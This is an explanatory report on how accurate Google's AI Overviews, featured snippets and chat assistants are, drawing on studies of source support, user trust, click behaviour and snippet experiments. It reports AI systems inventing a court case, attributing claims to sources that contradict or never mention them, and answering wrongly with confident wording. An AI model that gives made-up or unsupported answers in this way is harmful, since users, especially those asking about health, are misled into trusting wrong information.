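The researchers also asked about events that had never happened, such as a Senate vote "yesterday" on a child safety bill. AI Mode corrected the false premise about 80% of the time, but overviews did so only about half the time. One overview made up an entire Supreme Court case, including a defendant and a unanimous ruling. The snippet in the Snoopy example, four years earlier, had at least contained a true date. False premises were still a problem, and the answers had become harder to dismiss.

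Among the history questions, 43% of repeated, identical searches produced responses that differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. Someone who checks an overview by searching again may see a different answer, with no sign of which is better. Common Sense Media sent Google a draft before publication, and Google said it had since made changes to address some of the prompts.

### Guessing or declining to answer

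The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often chat assistants give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. According to The Decoder, it was 38 percentage points lower for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the earlier Gemini 3.

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". The calculation leaves out every question that the model got right, so a rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of its answers were wrong. If a model with that rate answered 90% of a set of questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on 60% of the rest, or 6% of the whole set. If it answered only 40% correctly, it would be wrong on 36% of the set.

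The 2017 test shows how far the two kinds of rate can differ. The first two columns of figures below come from Perficient, and the other two are calculated from them. The last column is similar to Artificial Analysis's measure, but Perficient also counts incomplete answers and jokes as failures.

| System | Questions answered | Answers fully correct | Faulty answers, as a share of all questions | Faulty answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
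|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 74.3% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Google Assistant | 68.1% | 90.6% | 6.4% | 17% |
| Cortana | 56.5% | 81.9% | 10.2% | 19% |
| Siri | 21.7% | 62.2% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Alexa | 20.7% | 87.0% | 2.7% | 3% |

Alexa has the lowest figure in the last column because it left nearly four-fifths of the questions unanswered. Of the answers it did give, 13% were faulty, compared with 2.6% of Google Search's. A user who has just received an answer needs to know the share of answers that are right, while a user choosing between systems also needs to know how many questions each can answer. Trying to answer more questions can also lower accuracy. When Perficient repeated its test in 2019, accuracy appeared to have fallen for all the assistants, most of all for Cortana. Search Engine Land suggested that Cortana's drop could be because it was attempting more questions.

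How much a system should guess depends partly on what the user has left if it declines to answer. Suppose a right answer gains the user 1 point and a wrong one loses them 4. If declining leaves the user with nothing, as it often does in a chat, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 80%. If declining leaves the user with a list of search results worth half a point, the chance has to be above 90%. A search engine can therefore be more cautious than a chat assistant, and in 2017 Google Search gave only its ordinary results for about a quarter of the questions.

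Google still holds some answers back. In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the search, compared with 1% of the visible ones. When the page also had a snippet, 31% of the hidden overviews were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. The screening seems to remove worse answers, though it may also remove some good ones.

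Declining to answer helps only if the rest of the page is good. When a tester told AI Mode "I feel like I am a burden to my family", which can be a sign of suicidal thoughts, it gave no response of its own. Common Sense Media found that the links it showed instead included forums where people discuss suicide.

A search engine can also answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Until 2018, a Google search for how the Romans told time at night produced a snippet about sundials. Google explained that its systems didn't have enough confidence in an answer about night, so they used an answer to "How did Romans tell time" without telling the user. The company was considering a label above such snippets to show which question they answered.

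## Whether the cited sources support the answer

Someone who doubts an AI Overview about melatonin will probably start with the links beside it. Those links are a good check only if the answer names a source, the source exists, the page contains what the answer attributes to it, and the page is reliable. An answer can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a true statement can carry a link to a page that never mentions it.

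### Snippets and knowledge panels

A featured snippet does well on most of these tests. It cites one page, the page existed when Google copied it, and the wording is the page's own. But the copy can lose context, as the snippets about Jimmy Gomez did. Opening the link would have helped people who asked about Los Angeles County, because the rest of the article makes clear that it covers a single district. The reader who asked about eggs in pregnancy would have found the same error on the page itself.

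Facts in knowledge panels are harder to trace, because a link to Wikipedia or an official site doesn't show where each one came from. This hardly matters for the height of a tower, since dozens of pages give the same figure, but readers need to know who produced a disputed figure, such as the number of people killed in a war.

### Overviews with no sources

Each of the 7,583 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one link, and the median was eight.

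In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026, all from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled for testing AI. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them, and 9.4% of those overviews cited no sources. The share was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4% for low-risk ones. Many HealthBench questions are much longer than an ordinary search, which explains some of the missing sources. Among single messages of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of overviews cited none.

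Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 searches in both 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. Google's AI answers showed references 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time for searches about Covid. Answers about health seem to lack sources fairly often, which is unfortunate because people have good reason to check them.

### Checking overviews claim by claim

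Xu and colleagues used an AI model to split each overview into individual factual claims, then compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. They checked 98,020 claims and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A director won his first Oscar for a screenplay, and a source states this directly |
| Vague | 4.4% | A ceremony will end at about 10:30 p.m., which the sources only imply |
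| Ambiguous | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but the sources disagree about the year |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the source describes a flyby |
| Omitted | 7.0% | A certain website sells tickets to a festival, and no source mentions that website |

The last three labels cover the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with each other, and for 7.0%, the claim did not appear in the text the researchers had retrieved.

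Contradictions are rarer than omissions but more worrying. Aral and colleagues describe an overview, found by researchers at the University of Washington, which claimed that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study behind it had found the higher risk in women who did *not* have one. The Decoder reports a milder case from Oumi's test for The New York Times. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the wrong river.

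The 11.0% is probably closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. Two people relabelled 100 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 98, so the grading seems reliable. However, the researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would count as omitted. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages caused a similar problem, because the forecast had often changed by the time the researchers saved the page.

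The test was generous, though, in that a claim passed if any cited page supported it. A user who opens only one or two links could easily miss that page.

### One claim in nine, or half of all answers?

Oumi found that in October 2025, 37% of correct overviews had links that did not fully support the answer. By February 2026 the figure had risen to 56%, even though overall accuracy had improved.

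It is tempting to conclude that one of the two studies must be wrong. But Oumi's figure is a share of answers and the 11.0% is a share of claims, and an answer with many claims has many chances to fail. If each claim lacks support 11% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim is

1 − 0.89ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one unsupported claim |
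|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 13 | 78% |

With seven claims, the result matches Oumi's 56%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different searches and graders, and claims in the same answer don't really fail independently.

That last assumption does not hold in the data from Xu and colleagues. Their overviews averaged about 13 claims, so the formula predicts that 78% of them would contain an unsupported claim, but 58.1% did. Unsupported claims tend to cluster, with none in 41.9% of overviews and more than half of the claims unsupported in 2.7%. Still, 58.1% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim even though only 11.0% of all claims lacked support.

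The table is also a reason for some caution about the rise from 37% to 56%. If overviews grew from four claims to seven, the figure would rise by that much even if each claim was as well supported as before. If the answers instead had seven claims in both rounds, the failure rate per claim would have gone from about 6% to 11%. Without the lengths of the answers, we can't tell whether Google's citations got worse or its overviews got longer.

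The rate that matters depends on how much of the answer the reader uses. A traveller who only wants to know when to take melatonin needs that one claim to be sound. The rate per answer matters more to someone who follows the whole overview, including the dose and the warnings about other medicines.

### A harsher result for health

Health was the best-supported subject in the study by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported. But Agnoli and colleagues estimated that only 56.7% of the statements they could check against a cited page were supported, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, for example, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

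The gap is probably due in part to HealthBench questions being harder than trending searches, but within HealthBench, support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. The difference in method may matter more. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages cited for each statement, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. Xu and colleagues' health figure also comes from only 74 overviews.

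Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, the model Oumi had built and used in its own test, and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67% of the statements supported, while HallOumi judged only 54% supported. Correcting for this strictness raised the study's figure from 47.1% to 56.7%. The same strictness may make Oumi's figure of 56% of answers without full support too high.

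How well the sources supported an overview's statements had almost nothing to do with its quality. Physicians had listed the points that a good answer to each question should include or avoid, and an AI model scored the overviews against these lists. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better than the rest. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

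One possible reason is that the model behind the overviews relies mostly on what it learned in training. Another is that it writes the answer first and finds matching links afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues can't tell these apart. Their scores also penalised missing advice much more than false statements, so they are an imprecise test of whether a supported sentence is more likely to be true than an unsupported one. But the result is evidence against treating links as a sign that a health answer is good.

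### The dispute over source quality

An overview can report its sources faithfully and still be wrong if the sources are unreliable, and the studies disagree about how reliable they are. Aral and colleagues found that AI answers cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility sources than ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while the sites on the first page of results averaged 0.611.

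Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two studies rated sources. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts news sites into broad classes, so a rigorous newspaper and a partisan one can fall in the same class. Xu and colleagues used a score called PC1, which combines several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.000 on it, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

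This explanation is not very convincing, because Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with factuality ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the overviews still scored higher (0.696 versus 0.590). The searches are a more likely cause. About half of the trending searches were about sport, and 41% of the links on the first page led to social media and other user-generated content, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Sites like these lower the first page's average.

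In another check, the researchers looked only at sites that also appeared in a second set of ratings, and the gap on the PC1 scale shrank from 0.122 to 0.008. A fourth measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, showed no significant difference. The top one to three ordinary results also scored higher than the overviews' sources. So the finding seems to be mostly that overviews cite less social media than the first page contains. This is a real advantage, but a narrower one than "more credible sources" suggests.

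For health searches, Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in overviews were slightly worse than the top five results on four of six standard criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding. Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often than ordinary results did, and hospitals and government services less often. The criteria concern how open a page is about its authorship and funding, not whether its advice is correct.

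Of the domains the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results. Links to these sites scored slightly higher on the PC1 scale than the overviews' other links, so their absence from the first page was not in itself a warning sign.

Xu and colleagues also describe source quality and claim support as largely independent, though they report no test of this. If they are right, readers can infer little from a trusted source's name about whether the cited page contains the claim, and Google could not fix unsupported claims just by choosing better sources.

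### Chat assistants

The best-known test of assistants' citations dates from early 2025, so it is already old. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, which linked to an error page in 154 of its 200 responses. The tools' answers rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

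The testers had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original in its first three results, so the task was easy for a search engine. But few people use an assistant to trace a quotation, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how often an assistant cites the wrong page when someone asks about a topic such as jet lag.

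Later tests used more ordinary research questions and found fewer invented sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research tools, most of them from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed to open. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and so had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those pages may have been real. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing their own links, fewer than 1% of the links were dead.

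In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports using web search, then checked each citation. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 steps to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as relevant as before. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Some of the failures may come from the scoring, which applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one.

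Two other audits found a similar pattern. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% in AI search and research tools, and tools that listed more sources did not necessarily support their statements better. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave three models unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers they cited existed, but only 37% fully supported the claim. Another 47% supported part of it, and 16% were the wrong paper. A second AI grader judged 11% to be the wrong paper.

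These tests all involve long, difficult research tasks and models that newer versions have since replaced, so a short reply about melatonin may well do better. The pattern still matters for anyone deciding whether to check a citation, because a reader can spot a dead link in seconds but may need several minutes to discover that a relevant page doesn't contain the claim. A reader who only skims the page may be wrongly reassured.

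A source can also pass all of these tests and not be what it seems. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A voter who opened the link might find the sentence the chatbot had summarised but still not learn who had paid for it.

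People notice some of these problems when they look closely. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports the study in which 13 of 21 participants came across unused sources. The participants had technical expertise and asked about their own fields. All 21 complained of citations that didn't support the statement beside them, and 18 complained of statements with no citation. Nineteen noticed an answer that gave only one side of a source that covered both. Twelve found that separately numbered sources contained the same or nearly the same text, which makes a claim look better supported than it is.

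One participant found a correct statement that was not on the page it cited, and said, "I don't know where it's even getting this information from." They could tell it was correct only because they already knew the subject. The study had also asked participants to think aloud and explore the links, which most people do far less often at home.

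## What people say about trust and what their clicks show

Participants in that study were asked to explore the links. Without such a request, people open very few links, although about half of those who see AI answers in search say they have at least some trust in the answers.

### What surveys ask

In 2012 Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that 73% of search engine users in the United States thought most or all of the information they found through search was accurate and trustworthy. They were judging web pages that they had usually picked from the search results themselves, so the figure is a poor baseline for opinions of answers written by AI.

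Pew Research Center asked about those answers directly in August 2025. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 53% of American adults who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. Another 46% had little or no trust. Republicans and Democrats trusted the summaries almost equally, while people with high incomes were more trusting (63%) than people with low incomes (50%).

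The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, gives a similar figure in its *Generative AI and news report 2025*. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in summer 2025. Of those who had seen an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week, 50% said they trusted such answers.

The two surveys probably report different levels of distrust because they offered different options. Pew gave respondents no neutral option. The Reuters Institute let people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers, and between a quarter and a third did so. That leaves at most about a quarter who distrusted them or had no opinion, compared with Pew's 46%. Many who told Pew they had "not much" trust might have chosen a neutral option if there had been one.

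Two surveys asked about chat assistants. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers trust in news from chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports how helpful people find chatbots' health information.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
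| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | US adults who had seen AI summaries in search | Trust in the information | 6% a lot, 47% some |
| Reuters Institute, summer 2025 | People in six countries who had seen an AI search answer in the past week | Trust in the answers | 50% |
| Reuters Institute, summer 2025 | All respondents in the same countries | Trust in ChatGPT | 29% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | All respondents in a global survey | Trust in news from chatbots | 20% |
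| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | US adults who use chatbots for health | Helpfulness of the information | 47% extremely or very, 48% somewhat |

The 29% who trust ChatGPT are a share of everyone surveyed, including people who had never used it or had no opinion of it, so the higher figure of 50% for AI search answers doesn't show that people trust ChatGPT less. In the 2026 survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall figure was 20%, close to that of non-users, because there are many more of them. The gap between users and non-users could mean that using a chatbot builds trust, or that people who distrust chatbots avoid them.

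Some people avoid chatbots partly because the answers may be inaccurate, and surveys of chatbot users leave these people out. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults never use chatbots, and that most of these non-users gave possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons.

The health survey produced the most favourable answers in the table, but it asked about helpfulness, not accuracy. People can find an answer helpful because it is quick or free, or because it suggests what to ask a doctor, without being sure that it is right. The respondents had also chosen to ask a chatbot, whereas AI summaries appear in search results whether or not people ask for them. Only 20% of the people who had seen these summaries told Pew that they were extremely or very useful.

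In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Many wrote that they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere.

People who trusted the answers were more likely to report clicking regularly (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%). If people used links mainly to check doubtful answers, we would expect the opposite. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the sources match them. Another possibility is that people who distrust AI answers skip both the answers and their links.

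### Leaving without a click

Browsing records don't depend on people's memories or on how careful they want to appear, but it is hard to tell what a click, or the lack of one, means.

In 2009 Li, Huffman and Tokuda argued that a search without a click can be a success. They called it "good abandonment" when a user leaves without clicking or searching again because the results page has met their need, as it might for someone checking a football score. They found more potential for it in phone searches than in PC searches. But they inferred good abandonment from the searches, not from the users, so they could estimate only how often abandonment might have been good. Chilton and Teevan faced the same problem with Bing's answer boxes in 2011.

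*Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason et al., 2023) analysed browsing records from well before AI Overviews and found that some of the boxes Google adds to its results pages reduced clicks to other companies' websites and kept people on the page for longer. The extra time suggests that people were reading the boxes, but not that they believed them.

### A month of searches by 900 Americans

Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to study AI Overviews in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They studied 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their own devices. In March 2025 these people made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview.

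The table shows what they did after each visit. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again, or went to a site not listed on the page | 65% | 69% |

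People clicked results about half as often when the page had an overview, and they hardly ever opened the overview's sources. They were also more likely to end the session, which the researchers defined as leaving the browser for five seconds or more. They could have left because they had found the answer or because they had been interrupted.

The largest group did neither. Someone who doubted an overview and checked it with a second search would be in the last row, along with someone who was still looking for an answer.

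People probably overestimate how often they click the sources in overviews. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third said they always or often click. If they clicked for only half of the overviews they saw, and nobody else ever clicked, the rate would be about 17%, compared with the 1% in Pew's tracking data. The survey covered other countries as well as the United States, and Pew counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. The Reuters Institute nevertheless considered its survey answers broadly in line with Pew's data.

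Pew's click rates may be too low. The software recorded which addresses people visited but not what the results pages looked like, so the researchers collected the pages on 10 and 11 April, 10 to 41 days after the original searches. Some results had probably changed by then. If someone had clicked a page that later dropped out of the results, the researchers would have counted it as a visit to an unlisted site. Some searches may also have gained or lost an overview, which would tend to make the difference between the two columns look smaller. Google dismissed the study when Pew first published the findings in 2025, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

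Longer searches and questions were also more likely to produce an overview, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview as without one. But the model couldn't adjust for other differences, such as whether the question had a short answer, and the researchers don't claim that overviews caused the drop in clicks.

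Personal habits made an even bigger difference than overviews did. In the same model, someone more inclined to click than about five-sixths of the participants had roughly five times the average participant's odds of clicking. The overall click rate of 8% therefore combines people who open results fairly often with people who almost never do.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

To measure the effects of overviews, researchers have to decide at random who sees them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this without Google's help. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had planned for roughly 1,500 in their registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). They had each participant install a Chrome extension on a desktop computer and promised a bonus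 for keeping it for two weeks.

The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. One group of 396 used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that overviews reduced clicks on organic results by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. These are revised figures; the April draft reported 38% and 33%. They apply only to searches for which Google had an overview to show, about 41% of the total. The number of searches people made didn't change.

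PPC Land reports the rates behind the second percentage: 73% of these searches ended without a click when people saw the overview, and 54% did when the extension hid it. So of every 100 such searches, about 54 would have ended without a click anyway, and the overview added about 19 more. It therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the zero-click searches on pages that show one.

Not all of the other 54 were cases of good abandonment. Agarwal and Sen counted a search as zero-click if the user opened no outside page through an unpaid link, so someone who clicked an advertisement, or reworded the search three times before finding anything useful, would also add to the total.

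In the April draft, 60% of all searches by people who used Google as usual were zero-click, counting searches with and without an overview. This is a recent estimate for the United States, but it comes from a few hundred paid participants using desktop computers. It leaves out phones, where people may be more likely to get what they need from the results page.

The experiment also suggests that Pew's observational comparison was roughly right about the size of the effect. In the April draft, people who used Google as usual made 0.38 clicks per search when there was an overview and 0.63 when there wasn't, or 40% fewer, which is close to the 38% difference found through random assignment. When the extension hid the overviews, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have had one (0.61) as on other searches (0.66). At least for these participants, overviews didn't appear mainly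 on searches where people would have clicked much less anyway.

The two studies also roughly agree on the share of clicks that go to cited sources. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. In Pew's study, people clicked these links on 1% of visits to pages with an overview, but they clicked any link on only about 9% of those visits, so cited sources received about one click in nine.

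Almost the whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding these raised clicks per search by 88%, while hiding overviews further down made no measurable difference. Google decides where each overview goes, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that many people read whatever comes first and stop there.

### Fewer clicks, but no more satisfaction

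At the end of the two weeks, the groups with and without overviews gave practically the same ratings for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. One might expect the group with overviews to be more satisfied if overviews saved people the trouble of clicking.

Overviews may still have benefits. In Seufert's podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged that people might forget a slight convenience by the time they fill in a survey two weeks later. Saving 20 seconds on a search, for example, is easy to forget. After the main experiment, the researchers swapped the two groups, and hiding overviews again led to more clicks.

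There is no clear sign that overviews mainly prevented idle visits. The revised paper found no meaningful difference between people with and without overviews in how long they stayed on the pages they opened, how often they went straight back to the results, or how often they left within ten seconds. Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing an overview are of higher quality, but if overviews mainly removed idle clicks, people without them should have made more short, unproductive visits. The measures show that people engaged with the pages, but not whether they learned anything that the overview had got wrong.

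The people sent to AI Mode clicked the least and were the least satisfied. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. They rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale and the quality of the information 1.15 points lower.

Many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory. Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the first to leave, in which case the average experience was even worse than the ratings suggest. The participants also hadn't chosen AI Mode and couldn't easily switch back for searches it didn't suit. People who choose a chat assistant for themselves may well be happier with it.

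At the end of the experiment, the three groups expressed about the same trust in AI-generated information, although they had used very different versions of Google for two weeks and clicked at very different rates. A survey of trust alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

The researchers had also asked about trust at the start. In the April draft, among people who saw overviews, those with high trust in AI made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid the overviews, this gap shrank to about 0.02. That would fit with trust leading people to accept an overview without looking further, but the change in the gap wasn't statistically significant. In the Reuters Institute survey, however, people with high trust said they clicked more. The results may conflict partly because the survey asked only about links in the AI answer, while the experiment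 counted clicks anywhere on the page.

Comfort with AI tools had a clearer effect. People who were comfortable using them cut their clicks significantly more when an overview appeared. So did people over 37, the median age. But people can be comfortable with a tool without believing what it tells them, and the older participants may have found it more tiresome to open several pages.

### What a missing click can mean

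Suppose three travellers search for whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and the overview they see gives the wrong time to take it. The first only wanted to know whether melatonin works, and gets the right answer. The second believes the whole overview and will take the pill at the wrong time. The third loses interest halfway through the first sentence. All three close the browser without clicking anything, so their browsing logs look the same and can't show which of them believed the overview.

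Only the second has overrelied on the answer. Even then, not checking may have been reasonable if the traveller had little to lose from an error.

A low click rate is poor evidence that people are content with an answer, or that they have been fooled by it. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary of the experiment from Agarwal's business school, infers from the missing clicks that users were content with the answers on Google's page. Some, like the first traveller, no doubt were. But people who saw overviews were no more satisfied than people who didn't, and the AI Mode group clicked least and was the least satisfied.

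Clicks are also ambiguous, because a visit to a newspaper's website can come from interest in the story or from doubt about the answer. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 51% of people who clicked through from chatbots to news sources did so for more detail, compared with 59% of those who clicked through from search engines. The chatbot group was more likely to be verifying the news or finding out about the source.

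The 2026 survey also shows that click figures can mislead when they include people who don't use chatbots for news. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often clicked through from chatbots, compared with 19% from search. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to more than four in ten of those users.

More detailed logs would help somewhat. Someone who reads an overview and immediately rephrases the search probably wasn't satisfied. Asking people a short question on the screen after each search could record small conveniences that they forget within two weeks, although it might make them more careful than usual.

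But neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen graded the accuracy of the overviews people saw, so their studies can't show whether people clicked more when an overview was wrong. Equal click rates for right and wrong overviews would suggest that readers weren't noticing the errors. They wouldn't prove it, because a reader who spots a mistake may just close the page, and the log would look the same as if they had believed the overview.

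## Experiments with right and wrong answers at the top of a results page

Experimenters build their own results pages to find out whether people notice a wrong answer. They choose what appears at the top, then ask people what they believe after reading it.

### A wrong snippet above balanced results

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (2022), Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler gave 96 people in the United Kingdom four medical questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether sealants prevent tooth decay, whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, and whether traction helps with low back pain. According to reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical treatments, the first two treatments work and the other two don't. The researchers chose these questions because most of the 28 people in a preliminary survey were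 unsure of the answers.

Participants answered each question, read a results page, rated the credibility of every result on it, and then answered again. Half of the ten results favoured the right answer and half the wrong one. Everyone saw four kinds of page, each with a different question. One kind had only ordinary results. The other three had a featured snippet at the top, which gave the right answer on one, the wrong answer on another, and the opposite of the participant's first answer on the third.

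| Top of the page | Right answers before | Right answers after | Confidence before (out of 7) | Confidence after (out of 7) | Credibility of the top result (11-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 69.8% | 65.6% | 3.61 | 4.41 | 6.49 |
| Right snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% | 3.54 | 4.89 | 6.83 |
| Wrong snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% | 3.36 | 4.89 | 8.53 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% | 3.53 | 4.57 | 8.03 |

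Sixty of the 96 people had the right answer before they saw a wrong snippet, and only 31 had it afterwards. Confidence rose on every page and ended at exactly the same level after a wrong snippet as after a right one, so people could not tell from their confidence that they had been misled.

Overall, 75% of participants ended up agreeing with a right snippet and 68% with a wrong one. User B in the earlier example behaved similarly, accepting right and wrong answers equally often.

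Participants also rated the wrong snippets as more credible than the right ones. This may not be true of wrong snippets in general. The researchers used one right and one wrong passage for each question, eight in all, so a few convincing passages or familiar websites could account for the difference. Snippets as a group scored higher than the top ordinary result, but the right ones scored only slightly higher.

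### A test statistic that is too large

The paper reports that all four changes in accuracy were statistically significant, even the small drop on the page without a snippet, but that calculation has a problem.

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores everyone whose answer stayed the same. It compares the number of people who switched from right to wrong, b, with the number who switched from wrong to right, c:

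(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If all 96 people switched in the same direction, the result would be about 94, or 96 in the simpler version of the test that doesn't subtract 1. No set of 96 paired answers can produce a higher figure, but the paper reports 225.73 for the wrong snippet.

The likely explanation is that the test counted each answer ten times. The paper's comparison of how long people took implies 3,840 rows of data, or 96 people times four pages times ten credibility ratings. Each row probably held one rating and a copy of the person's answer to the medical question. Counting every answer ten times reproduces all four reported statistics and also gives the number of people who must have switched each way.

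| Top of the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Reported statistic | Statistic with each answer counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snippet | 14 | 10 | 6.34 | 0.4 |
| Right snippet | 10 | 24 | 56.83 | 5.0 |
| Wrong snippet | 33 | 4 | 225.73 | 21.2 |
| Snippet contradicting the participant | 29 | 23 | 6.69 | 0.5 |

By the usual standard, a result above 3.84 is significant. The percentages in the first table are unaffected, because copying every answer ten times doesn't change a proportion. The evidence that wrong snippets do harm also remains strong, because if people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split as uneven as 33 to 4 would occur about one time in a million.

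The evidence that right snippets helped is weaker, and it wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for running four tests. The drop from 67 right answers to 63 without a snippet could easily be chance. So could the drop after a contradicting snippet, even though more than half of the participants switched answers in that case. Some had started out right and others wrong, so most of the switches cancelled out.

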